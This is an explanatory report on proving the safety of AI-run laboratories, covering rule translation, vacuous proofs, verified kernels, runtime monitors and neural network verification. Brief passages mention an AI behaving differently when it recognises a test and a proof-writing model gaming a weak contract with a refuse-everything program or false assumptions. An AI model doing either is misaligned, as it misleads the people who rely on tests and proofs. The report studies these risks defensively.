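Laboratories already have safety rules in manuals and data sheets, but turning them into formulas by hand is slow. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, trained a language model to do it. The model fills in six fields for each rule. For hydrochloric acid, the rule "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations" becomes:

- **Type:** chemical incompatibility
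- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach
- **Actions covered:** pour, transfer, mix
- **Condition:** the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block the action

Ordinary software then turns the fields into a runtime monitor, so no language model is involved while the robot moves.

The team collected 203 rules from laboratory manuals, the hazard statements in the PubChem database, a chemical safety reference, and experts who wrote rules for robot controllers. Rewording them produced 812 examples, which five people reviewed. To see how well the model works on unfamiliar writing, they trained it on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this for each source. They also ran the resulting monitors on a simulated laboratory robot.

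| Translator | Actions covered (F1) | Condition exactly right | Runs with an unsafe event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 62.4 | 11.4% | 39.5% |
| Simple pattern matching | 58.7 | 15.8% | 34.2% |
| LabGuard | 79.4 | 23.1% | 23.8% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the model finds most of the right actions and adds few wrong ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives LabGuard an F1 of 76.5 on what appears to be the same test.

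The drop in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% comes from better translation. It does not measure the benefit of monitors, because the untuned model's rules were also turned into monitors. The safety layer itself recorded the unsafe events in these runs, so the figures may omit any it failed to recognise.

In a separate test with 70 unsafe scenarios, monitors built from human-labelled rules caught 54, and LabGuard's caught 41. The difference of 13 was due to translation failures. The remaining 16 scenarios needed kinds of monitor that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks a reaction as it gives off heat, so LabGuard would have missed them even with a perfect translation. The example bench's delayed hazard, in which unreacted reagent builds up in a cold vessel, is of this kind.

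LabGuard is much better at recognising which actions a rule covers than at stating the rule's condition, so it is useful for first drafts of a kernel's specification but unsuitable for writing one without review. If the model writes 800 °C instead of 80 °C, a proof tool can still prove that the kernel enforces that incorrect rule. Some of the inexact conditions may be harmless, since Yang and colleagues note that even their more lenient score can treat the equivalent conditions "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different.

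LabGuard uses a small model, and the larger models in the comparison are well behind today's best, so newer models would probably translate the rules more accurately. But a laboratory needs every rule to be right. If a model translated each rule correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, the probability of translating all 203 correctly would be 0.99²⁰³, or about 13%.

A person therefore has to review the formulas, but few chemists read temporal logic. A model checker could help by turning a formula back into examples. For the original door rule, it could show a run in which the pump stops and the door opens a second later. A chemist who thinks this shouldn't be allowed could reject the rule without reading the formula. An engineer could also have two different models translate the same sentence, then use a solver to look for a situation in which only one translation permits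 the command.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A correct formula may be provable only because the model excludes the runs in which it would fail. In differential dynamic logic, the language of the heater proof, a test removes every run in which its condition is false. Engineers use such tests to state assumptions about the surroundings, and the proof covers only the remaining runs. If the assumptions contradict each other, no runs remain, and the tool can prove anything, including that the vessel never gets warmer than −500 °C. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

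*On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) describes two less obvious versions of this problem. Its example is a safety controller that must stop a car before it reaches an obstacle. The controller reads the obstacle's position at the start of each cycle, and the position may change between cycles. The model assumes the obstacle is always at least the braking distance away. This seems reasonable, because no controller could avoid something that appears directly in front of a moving car.

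The controller has a serious fault because it checks only that the car can't reach the obstacle during the next cycle, and ignores the distance the car would then need to stop. Suppose a cycle lasts one second and the car is standing 1 metre from the obstacle. It can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 3. Even at full acceleration it would move only 1 metre in the next second, so the controller allows it to accelerate. The driving software chooses an acceleration of 1.8. A second later, the car has covered 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 metres to stop, but has only 0.1.

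A real car would crash. In the model, an obstacle 0.1 metres away breaks the assumption, so the run is discarded. Runs continue only if the obstacle has moved to at least 0.54 metres away. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore proves that the car never hits the obstacle, and every step of the proof is valid.

An engineer could make the same mistake with a laboratory waste bottle. A pump sends one unit of liquid into the bottle each second and keeps turning for two seconds after a stop command. A technician may swap the bottle at any time. If the pump is running and there is room for less than two units, nobody can prevent an overflow, so the engineer assumes that there is always room for at least two units at the start of each second. The kernel wrongly permits another second of pumping whenever there is room for one unit.

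| Time | Room in the real bottle | Kernel's decision | Does the run continue in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 units | Permit | Yes |
| 1 s | 1 unit | Permit | Only if a technician has just swapped the bottle |
| 2 s | None | Stop the pump | Only if a technician has just swapped the bottle |
| 4 s | 2 units have overflowed | None | No |

The proof succeeds because, in the model, a technician always arrives in time.

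The simplest remedy is to add a default case to the model that always allows the surroundings to stay as they are. The run in the table then continues, and the proof fails as it should. To prevent the overflow, the kernel has to require room for three units before it permits another second: one for that second and two for the time the pump takes to stop.

Selvaraj and colleagues also give a more general condition. Let s be the state of the machine, e the state of the surroundings, and ζ the invariant. The engineer lists the changes that the surroundings must always be free to make, and R(e, e₁) means that a change from e to e₁ is on the list. The condition, which must hold for all s, e and e₁, is:

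ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩ (e = e₁)

The angle brackets mean that at least one run of the environment model ends this way, so whenever the invariant holds, the model must allow every change on the list.

For the car, the list includes the obstacle staying where it is. The original proof's invariant, that the car has not passed the obstacle, fails the new condition. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop in time, meets it. The faulty controller doesn't preserve this stronger invariant, so it no longer passes. A corrected controller that includes the stopping distance passes.

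The second problem arises when the assumptions leave the controller nothing to do. In another version of the car model, the driving software never covers more than the braking distance in one cycle. The faulty controller passes again, and the proof would succeed without any controller.

This mistake would be easy to make in an AI-run laboratory. An engineer might assume that the planner never requests more than 5 millilitres a minute because its instructions forbid it. The proof could then depend entirely on the planner following its instructions. The engineer can check for this by deleting the kernel from the model and running the proof again, which should now fail. On the example bench, a model checker would quickly find the sequence "open door, start pump". But the waste bottle's proof would still succeed, because the model always leaves room for two units and only one flows each second.

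Selvaraj and colleagues applied both checks to a published model of the European Train Control System, and the model passed. The checks can therefore work on models that other people wrote, although one train model and one car are a small sample. A runtime monitor cannot replace the checks, because by the time it detected that the assumption about the waste bottle no longer held, it would be too late to stop the pump.

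### How accurate must a digital twin be?

A proof that relies on a digital twin needs a bound on the twin's error, and a good average match doesn't provide one. Suppose a twin predicts that a vessel will peak at 74 °C, and in 200 earlier runs its predictions were never more than 4 degrees too low. If all those runs stayed well below the vessel's temperature limit, they provide little evidence about what happens near it, and the vessel could still exceed 78 °C. For example, a second reaction that begins at 76 °C might not have occurred in any of them.

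A good match doesn't settle the twin's parameters either, as the incubator's two calibrations showed.

A crude model can be a better basis for a proof than a detailed one if it never underestimates the danger, as with the earlier rule that assumes all the unreacted reagent could react at once. A laboratory could use a detailed twin to plan experiments and a crude model like this to authorise them.

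### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Whether such limits can be found for real chemistry is part of a wider dispute about AI safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in dangerous roles should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Their design has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
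- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the outputs meet the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that they don't.

The AI itself can remain a black box. A safety kernel that checks commands against a digital twin has much the same structure.

The case for this design starts with the limits of testing. Testers can miss a dangerous input that somebody trying to cause harm may find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An AI might also recognise a test and behave differently in real use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear power plants should also have to meet strict safety standards.

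Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, replied to them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and considered the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantial. The objection is strongest for the outcomes that matter most. Proving that a new molecule won't poison anyone requires a model of the human body, which is much harder to build than the model of a door needed for a proof about a door. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal of this sort and compares its demands to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

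Predictions can also fail because the starting conditions differ from what the model assumes. A trace of metal in a badly washed flask can set off a reaction that a perfect model of the pure ingredients would not predict. Dalrymple and colleagues note a similar limit. Even a perfect model of physics, they write, could not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

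Nora Ammann replies that the model can be vague as long as it is correct. A model can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The same approach works for people. SARA shield, for example, predicts only how far a hand could get, not where it will go.

Dickson also takes the advocates to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe disagrees, because the specification can itself allow a stated probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

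(1 − ε)ⁿ

A bench that receives one command a minute receives 10,080 a week. If ε is one in a million, the bench has at least a 99% chance of getting through the week safely. If ε is one in ten thousand, that minimum drops to 36%. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, and there may be no data to support one for reactions that nobody has tried before.

Dalrymple and colleagues also make two more general arguments. The first is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it isn't evidence that the model is accurate enough. The second is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. That may be true of deliberate harm, but accidents, such as a flask exploding, can happen without anyone having predicted or planned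 them.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests avoiding the hardest modelling. In a comment on Nora Ammann's reply, he considers machines that make DNA to order. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible than having the machine work out whether a sequence is harmful, but the board then has to make that judgement, and the proof doesn't help if the board approves something dangerous.

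Hatfield-Dodds remained unconvinced, saying that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but objected that it would be pointless if advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This second objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can detect some of the model's errors. The first is harder to answer without working examples. Less than a year after the paper came out, another commenter replied that it was too early to expect them, and that projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would serve as tests. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme supports this line of research, and Dalrymple worked at the agency when the paper appeared.

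In an AI-run laboratory, what a proof can guarantee depends on the hazard. Heat suits a proof because the energy a mixture can release has an upper limit. Suppose chemists assume that no mixture in a sealed vessel can release more than 50 kilojoules per gram, which is over ten times the figure for TNT. Ten milligrams could then release at most 500 joules, enough to warm 50 grams of water by 2.4 °C. A kernel could let the planner try up to ten milligrams of an unfamiliar mixture without any model of how it reacts, and require an approved list for anything larger. No similar limit would protect against toxicity and still allow useful experiments, because some substances are deadly in far smaller amounts. The kernel can enforce rules about sealed enclosures and ventilation, but a proof cannot establish that the product itself is harmless.

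## Does the proof still hold for the code and hardware that run?

The proof holds for running equipment only if every part between the design and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Researchers have extended proofs about a design to cover its machine code, and at least one operating system has a thorough proof. Laboratory networks, device firmware and sensors rarely have such proofs, so engineers have to test them and add protection that doesn't depend on software.

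On the example bench, a "start pump" command depends on all of these links:

| Link | Example of a fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The programmer forgets the check on "close door" | Prove the program against the specification |
| Compiled code | The compiler translates a correct program wrongly | Use a verified compiler, or prove each translation |
| Operating system | Another program overwrites the kernel's record of the door | Use a verified system that keeps programs apart |
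| Network | A second computer sends "start pump" directly to the pump | Connect the pump only to the kernel's computer |
| Device firmware | The pump acknowledges "stop pump" and keeps turning | Measure the flow, and cut the power if it continues |
| Sensor | The door switch sticks and reports "closed" | Add a second switch of a different type |

Some of these faults cannot appear in a design. The heater proof uses real numbers, which have no largest value, but computers store numbers in a limited space. Suppose the program stores temperatures in hundredths of a degree as signed 16-bit integers. The largest value these can hold is 32,767, and anything larger wraps around to a negative number. A faulty heating element at 330 °C would be recorded as −325.36 °C, and the kernel would allow it more power.

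### Proving the source code

Deductive verification proves that a program meets a contract. The contract has a precondition, which must hold when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must then hold when it ends. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Frama-C provides similar verification for C, SPARK for a subset of Ada, and Verus for Rust.

In Dafny, the command check for the example bench takes ten lines:

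```
method Permit(c: Command, b: Bench) returns (ok: bool)
  requires Safe(b)
  ensures ok ==> Safe(After(b, c))
{
  ok := true;
  if c == OpenDoor  { ok := !b.pumpOn; }
  if c == CloseDoor { ok := !b.armInside; }
  if c == ArmIn     { ok := b.doorOpen; }
  if c == StartPump { ok := !b.doorOpen; }
}
```

Safe(b) is the bench's invariant, which combines the two door rules. After(b, c) is the state of the bench after it carries out command c. The programmer defines both separately. The "requires" line is the precondition and the "ensures" line is the postcondition. The symbol ==> means "implies" and ! means "not". If the program permits a command, the bench will still be safe afterwards.

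Dafny turns the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which looks for a state and a command that meet the precondition but break the postcondition. It finds none for these ten lines. If the programmer deletes the CloseDoor line, the solver returns the command "close door" with a state in which the arm is inside.

This contract is too weak because a program whose only instruction is "ok := false" would meet it. Replacing ==> with <==> ("if and only if") fixes this, since the program must then permit every command that leaves the bench safe. The ten lines also meet the stricter contract.

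A program that works through a list of commands needs a loop, and a solver cannot try lists of every length. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds each time the loop begins another pass:

```
while i < |cmds|
  invariant 0 <= i <= |cmds|
  invariant Safe(b)
{
  var ok := Permit(cmds[i], b);
  if ok { b := After(b, cmds[i]); }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

Dafny proves that the bench is safe before the first pass through the loop and that each pass keeps it safe. This is the induction from the bench's original proof, applied to program code. To prove that a pass keeps the bench safe, Dafny needs only Permit's contract, not its code. The first invariant also lets Dafny prove that the program never reads past the end of the list.

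The proof takes the definition of After on trust, so the slow door remains a problem if After closes it instantly.

### An operating system with its own proof

A verified program can still fail if other software changes its memory. The operating system's kernel, which controls memory, processor time and access to hardware, is supposed to prevent this. The safety kernel is a separate program that runs on top of it. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Linux has about ten critical vulnerabilities a year. A safety kernel running on Linux has all that code in its trusted computing base.

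seL4 is a much smaller operating system kernel, with 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. The seL4 project lists four kinds of machine-checked proof, though not every version of seL4 has all of them:

- **Functional correctness:** the C code does what its specification describes and nothing else.
- **Security:** a program cannot change data, learn information or take resources from other programs without authorisation.
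- **Binary correctness:** the machine code behaves as the C code does.
- **Initialisation:** when the computer starts, each program gets exactly the access rights in the engineer's plan.

The third proof removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. An automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the C code, so a bug in the compiler makes the check fail. For example, according to the seL4 project (2026), version 14.2 of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated one of seL4's operations for RISC-V processors.

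The other approach is to prove the compiler correct once and for all. CompCert is a C compiler with such a proof. Researchers tested it with randomly generated programs for about six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested.

The original proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years. It was 200,000 lines long and covered 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

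A safety kernel should take far less effort to verify than seL4. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held for very small programs, a specification one-twentieth the size of seL4's would need a four-hundredth of the effort, or about ten days. This is a rough guess, because it extends a trend from large proofs to a small one. It also covers only the code, and working out what the rules should be could easily take longer.

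The proofs seem to have been worth the effort. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover.

### Keeping the planner away from the pump

seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give a program the right to use one thing, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program. A program without the token for the pump has no way to address the pump.

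On the example bench, an engineer could divide the software into these parts:

| Program | What it may use |
|---|---|
| Planner's software, in a Linux virtual machine | Its own memory and a channel to the safety kernel |
| Safety kernel | Its own memory and channels to the planner and the drivers |
| Pump driver | The pump's port and a channel to the safety kernel |
| Door driver | The door's port and a channel to the safety kernel |

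Even if the planner's software has bugs or runs code that a language model has just written, it can reach the pump only through the safety kernel and can't edit the kernel's rules. On this computer, seL4 therefore enforces two of Anderson's conditions, complete mediation and protection from tampering. But if the pump is also connected to the laboratory's network, seL4 can't block commands that arrive through that connection.

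The safety kernel also needs processor time. Heiser gives the example of a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time per run. A newer version of seL4 can limit how much time each program uses, so a busy network driver can't delay the loop. A proof that the code gives right answers doesn't show how long the code takes. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, therefore treats timing as a separate guarantee, which requires an upper limit on how long each operation can take.

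### When an assumption was wrong

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proofs. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines that run when the computer starts, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that no device overwrites seL4's memory. Many network cards and cameras write to memory directly, without going through the processor, so the drivers for such devices need proofs of their own.

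One of these assumptions, that operations on the processor's cache (a small, fast memory) work correctly, turned out to be false. In July 2026, the seL4 project announced that a program could crash the system by requesting cache maintenance for a block of memory that was no longer in use. The fault affected every earlier version for certain 32-bit Arm processors, including versions with a complete proof. The proof was still valid, but only under that assumption. A program needed unusually broad rights to cause the crash, and the standard tools for building static systems on seL4 don't grant them.

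In a laboratory, a crash like this would stop the safety kernel and might leave the heater on. A separate watchdog timer could cut the power, whatever caused the crash.

A laboratory also has to check which proofs apply to the processor it buys. In May 2026, seL4's *Verified Configurations* listed the binary proof for only one board, with a 32-bit Arm processor and no support for floating-point numbers. Most programs use these for fractions, so a kernel on that board would have to do its temperature calculations with integers. The 64-bit Arm version now has all its security proofs, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. The version that limits processor time has had a functional proof since July 2026, but only on 64-bit RISC-V.

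None of the configurations on the May list covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can write to. Heiser recommends using this hardware to isolate a driver borrowed from Linux. That is sensible for a laboratory camera, but this part of the isolation depends on testing and review rather than proof.

### From a physics proof to a running program

The heater proof also relies on a model of the physical world, and the world may not behave like the model. A program can check for this while it runs, but someone has to work out what it should check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives these checks from the model and its proof.

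Their example is a water tank with a maximum level m. The controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds, and the flow f into the tank raises the level at the rate f. The controller may choose any flow that satisfies:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If the maximum is 10, the level is 9.4 and the next measurement is at most 2 seconds away, f can be at most 0.3. The engineer first proves that any controller obeying this rule keeps the tank from overflowing.

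ModelPlex then takes the readings before and after each step and asks whether the model has any run that leads from one to the other. In differential dynamic logic, this is the formula:

⟨model⟩ (x = x⁺)

Here x⁺ is the new reading. A computer couldn't evaluate this formula quickly, because the model contains loops and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore converts the formula, proving each step, into ordinary arithmetic that implies it. This produces two monitors, one that checks that the controller's choice obeys the rule and one that checks that the next measurement fits the model. If the controller chose a flow of 0.1 and the level rises from 9.4 to 9.9 in 2 seconds, the second monitor raises an alarm because the model predicts 9.6. Some other source must be filling the tank, so the proof no longer applies.

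For the bench's heater, the first monitor would permit power only if M, the weighted mean of the liquid's and the element's temperatures, is at most 77.72 °C. The second would check that M rises by no more than 0.23 degrees a second with the power on, and not at all with it off. It would need a small tolerance because real sensor readings never match an equation exactly. If a reaction starts to give off heat, which the heater proof ruled out, M may rise with the power off, and the second monitor would detect that rise.

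By then the reaction is already under way, and switching off the heater may not be enough. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the fallback is provably safe only if the real equipment departs from the model by a bounded amount. Without such a bound, an alarm starts the response as early as possible but doesn't guarantee safety.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended this method to machine code. Their tool goes through three steps:

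1. It checks the engineer's proof that the model is safe.
2. It uses ModelPlex to build a "sandbox", a program that runs an unverified controller, checks each of its choices, and substitutes a safe fallback if a check fails.
3. It replaces real numbers with machine arithmetic and compiles the sandbox with CakeML, a compiler that has a machine-checked proof of its own.

Rounding is the main difficulty in the last step. Bohrer and colleagues use a robot that drives towards an obstacle. It may keep driving only if its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV, where V is its top speed and ε is the longest time until the next check. With a top speed of 0.2 metres per second and at most half a second between checks, it needs at least 0.1 metres. The sandbox stores each number as an interval that is certain to contain the true value. If the interval for d runs from 0.099 to 0.101 metres, the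 comparison with 0.1 is inconclusive, so the sandbox stops the robot. The proof allows this because stopping is always a permitted choice.

The team tested the result on an inexpensive robot. The same method would suit the bench's heater because its fallback, switching off, is just as simple. For rules with time limits, such as one about a slow door, *From Timed Automata to Go* combines code generated from a verified model with monitors for the unverified software around it.

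VeriPhy's trusted base includes the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), a small hand-written parser, and the software that solves arithmetic problems. Bohrer and colleagues also assume that the unverified controller can't write to the sandbox's memory. seL4 could provide this isolation. To join the VeriPhy and seL4 proofs into one, someone would have to show that both make the same assumptions about the processor.

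### A paint robot that passed its tests

The voltage controller in ABB's car-painting robots shows what can go wrong between software and hardware. The robots charge paint particles to between 40 and 90 kilovolts so that they stick to the car body. The air in the paint booth may contain flammable solvent, so a spark could start a fire. Murray, Anisi and colleagues (2020) examined the controller in *Safety Assurance of a High Voltage Controller for an Industrial Robotic System*. An earlier version of the controller's software had passed a hazard analysis and several rounds of tests but still contained serious faults.

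One fault required a particular order of events:

1. The controller's 24-volt supply signal failed while the operator's chosen voltage was above zero.
2. The software reset the chosen voltage to zero, but left on the signal that drives the high-voltage generator.
3. The supply signal came back, and the high voltage rose although nobody had requested it.

A limit check in the controller detected the rise and shut off the generator. In another fault, the controller froze when the supply signal failed. The limit check was part of the controller and did not trigger, so the high voltage stayed on until somebody reset the controller or turned it off.

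The team modelled the corrected software as a state machine and used two model checkers to prove five properties, which took a few minutes. The model represented the voltage only as "on" or "off", because including its physics would have produced too many states.

Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues (2021), in *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification*, added the physics. They wanted to prove that within 3 seconds of a new setting, the real voltage stays within 30% of it. They divided the problem into three parts:

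- A model of the software, for a model checker
- A model of the high-voltage hardware, which they fitted to laboratory measurements
- A "platform mapping" that records how each software signal connects to a physical one, for example that a supply between 18 and 24 volts counts as "on"

An analysis of the hardware alone showed that its output settles to within 15% of its input in about 0.37 seconds. The model checker for the software needed only this delay, not the equations behind it. With the mapping in place, it confirmed that the whole system follows the operator's setting. A laboratory could treat a heater or a pump the same way.

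The hardware was the weakest part of the proof. The team attempted a full proof for 10 days and gave up when it produced no result. They then ran searches for violations within a limited number of steps, up to about 2.1 billion, and found none. Each step represents a millionth of a second, so the longest search covered about 36 minutes of operation. The shortest, with 1,000 steps, covered a thousandth of a second and could not have found a violation, because the property applies only after 0.37 seconds.

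The team also tested only three input voltages (0, 5 and 10) and argued that the result holds for the whole range because the range includes these three. That doesn't follow, since a fault could occur at an untested voltage such as 7. The fitted equation is linear, so the conclusion is probably right, but it needs a separate argument.

The study has two other gaps that are common in such work. The researchers wrote the state machine by hand from the controller's C++ code, so a mistake in translation could hide a fault. They also assumed perfect sensors. If a voltage sensor reads low, the real voltage can be too high even when the software's readings match the operator's setting.

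### What runs in a typical laboratory

The usual software in an AI-run laboratory is much harder to verify than the paint robot's controller. A typical arrangement has these layers:

- **Python scripts** contain the experiment and often the safety checks as well. Python lets one part of a program replace another while it runs, so a script can switch off a check in the same program by accident.
- **ROS 2** carries messages between programs. Its access controls are optional, and without them any program on the network can send commands to a device.
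- **Vendor drivers** translate the messages into each instrument's own language. Many come without source code.
- **Firmware** runs inside the instrument. It may ignore a command without reporting an error, as one of the robot arms at the Hein Lab did, and an update can change its behaviour overnight.

Proving all of this correct would be an enormous task, and most of it doesn't need a proof. It is better to put the safety kernel below these layers, on its own small computer that controls the power to the heater, the pump and the door motor. A faulty Python script can then send a bad command, but it can't turn on the power itself. This works for equipment that is safe without power. It works less well for a robot arm, because the small computer can stop the arm but can't steer it around a flask, so the arm maker's own controller stays in the trusted computing base.

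Chemists could keep their Python scripts by running them in an isolated compartment on seL4. Heiser describes a shop payment terminal whose main program is written in Python and runs this way. The terminal uses LionsOS, a collection of small components for seL4, most of them under 500 lines. A second-year student wrote one of its network drivers in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same chip. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. Laboratory instruments would still need new drivers, and a driver for a closed instrument can only be as reliable as the manufacturer's description of the instrument.

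### Can AI write the proofs?

The high cost of proofs has kept them out of most software, and AI is reducing it quickly. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on these shares of the problems:

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
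| Verus (Rust) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These results date from September 2025, and current models probably do better. The three languages were tested on different problems, so the table is only a rough guide to which is easiest. *AlgoVeri* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it sets the same classical algorithms, such as searching a list, in all three.

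In Dafny and Verus, a solver finds most of the proof, and the model adds hints as "ghost code", which doesn't run with the program. In Lean, the model has to build the proof from individual steps.

At a success rate of 82%, the verifier rejects the other 18% of attempts, so a failure isn't dangerous. The laboratory loses only computing time and can try again. Language models are therefore better suited to writing proofs than to making safety judgements, where a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. Such tools can easily handle the ten-line check for the bench, and they could also redo the proof whenever the code changes. If proofs become easy enough to produce, laboratories could extend them from the kernel to drivers.

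People are still responsible for the specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues gave the models each specification in formal language. A model whose only goal is to pass the verifier can exploit a weak contract. Under the first version of the bench's contract, it could submit the program that refuses every command. It could also add an assumption that is never true, which would make the proof vacuous. A chemist and an engineer therefore still have to read the contract, and the laboratory should keep it in a file that the model can't edit and reject any proof that introduces new assumptions.

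### Why the hard-wired trip stays

Industry has long experience with equipment whose software might fail, and has written much of that experience into functional safety standards. Three of these standards are most relevant to a laboratory's heaters, pumps and robot arms.

**IEC 61508**, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Developers must show by calculation from component failure rates that the hardware meets these limits. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard prescribes how to develop and check it. The 2010 edition recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4, but doesn't make them compulsory. A proof doesn't replace the other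 requirements, such as tests and independent assessment.

**IEC 61511** applies the same approach to process plants, such as chemical works. It treats each safety function as a chain of a sensor, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, and the whole chain has to meet the target. The chain should also be separate from the ordinary control system. The standard requires regular "proof tests", but these are physical. A technician checks, for example, that the valve closes.

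ISO 13849 covers machinery, including robots, and grades safety functions from performance level a to e. The grade depends on how reliable the parts are, how many faults the system can detect, and whether it has a second channel that works if the first fails. For the bench's door, this could mean two switches and two relays, with a check that the switches always agree.

A university laboratory may not have to follow all three, but the separation they emphasize is useful anywhere. As an invented example, suppose the kernel fails to stop an overheating vessel once in 1,000 dangerous situations, and a thermal cut-out fails once in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 situations. Now suppose a bad thermometer causes one in 20 of the kernel's failures, and the cut-out uses the same thermometer. That fault alone makes both fail once in 20,000 situations, five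 times as often. The paint robot's limit check failed for a similar reason when the controller around it froze.

Murray and colleagues describe a general trend in robotics from relays to software, because software is cheaper and more flexible. The paint booths still have fences and minimum distances, and workers wear anti-static shoes. A laboratory should keep its physical protection too. A switch on the door can enforce the bench's pump rule without software by cutting the pump's power whenever the door opens. But the switch would cut the power even at a bad moment to stop dosing, so a well-designed kernel would keep the door closed while the pump is running, before the switch had to act.

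## Can the learned components themselves be verified?

Engineers can verify small learned controllers and partly verify networks that interpret camera images, but nobody can verify a large language model used as a planner. For an image network, a tool can prove that the answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, but not that the answer is right.

A learned component can have one of four roles in an AI-run laboratory:

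| Role | Example | A requirement somebody can write down | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level controller | A network sets the heater's power from two temperatures | The liquid stays at or below 80 °C | Each command changes the network's next input |
| Perception | A network reads the door's position from a camera | Slightly different brightness doesn't change the answer | Nobody can define a closed door in pixels |
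| Experiment optimizer | A statistical model chooses the next dosing rate | No chosen rate heats the vessel above 80 °C | Nobody knows how the vessel responds to untried rates |
| Planner | A language model writes the procedure | Every output is a valid command | "Never propose a dangerous experiment" has no formula |

The kernel's guarantee holds for any planner, so it doesn't need a proof about the language model. But it depends on every learned component the kernel uses, such as a network that reads the door's position.

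### Proving a bound on a network's output

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay the same after training, so a tool can try to prove a bound on the output that holds for every input in a region.

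Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Suppose y sets the speed of a pump, and a negative speed would make it run backwards. An engineer wants to prove that y is never negative. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the formula:

1. a + b lies between 0 and 2, and a − b lies between −1 and 1.
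2. ReLU(a + b) therefore lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(a − b) between 0 and 1.
3. y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too wide, so the property looks false. For y to be −1, a + b would have to be 0 while a − b was 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons use the same a and b.

A better method keeps the formula but replaces ReLU(a − b) with the straight line (a − b + 1)/2, which is never below it over this range. This gives y ≥ (a + 3b − 1)/2, which is at least −0.5. The bound is tighter but still allows a negative speed.

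Splitting the problem into two cases settles it:

- If a ≥ b, then ReLU(a − b) = a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b.
- If a ≤ b, then ReLU(a − b) = 0, so y = a + b.

Neither result can be negative, and the true range is 0 to 2.

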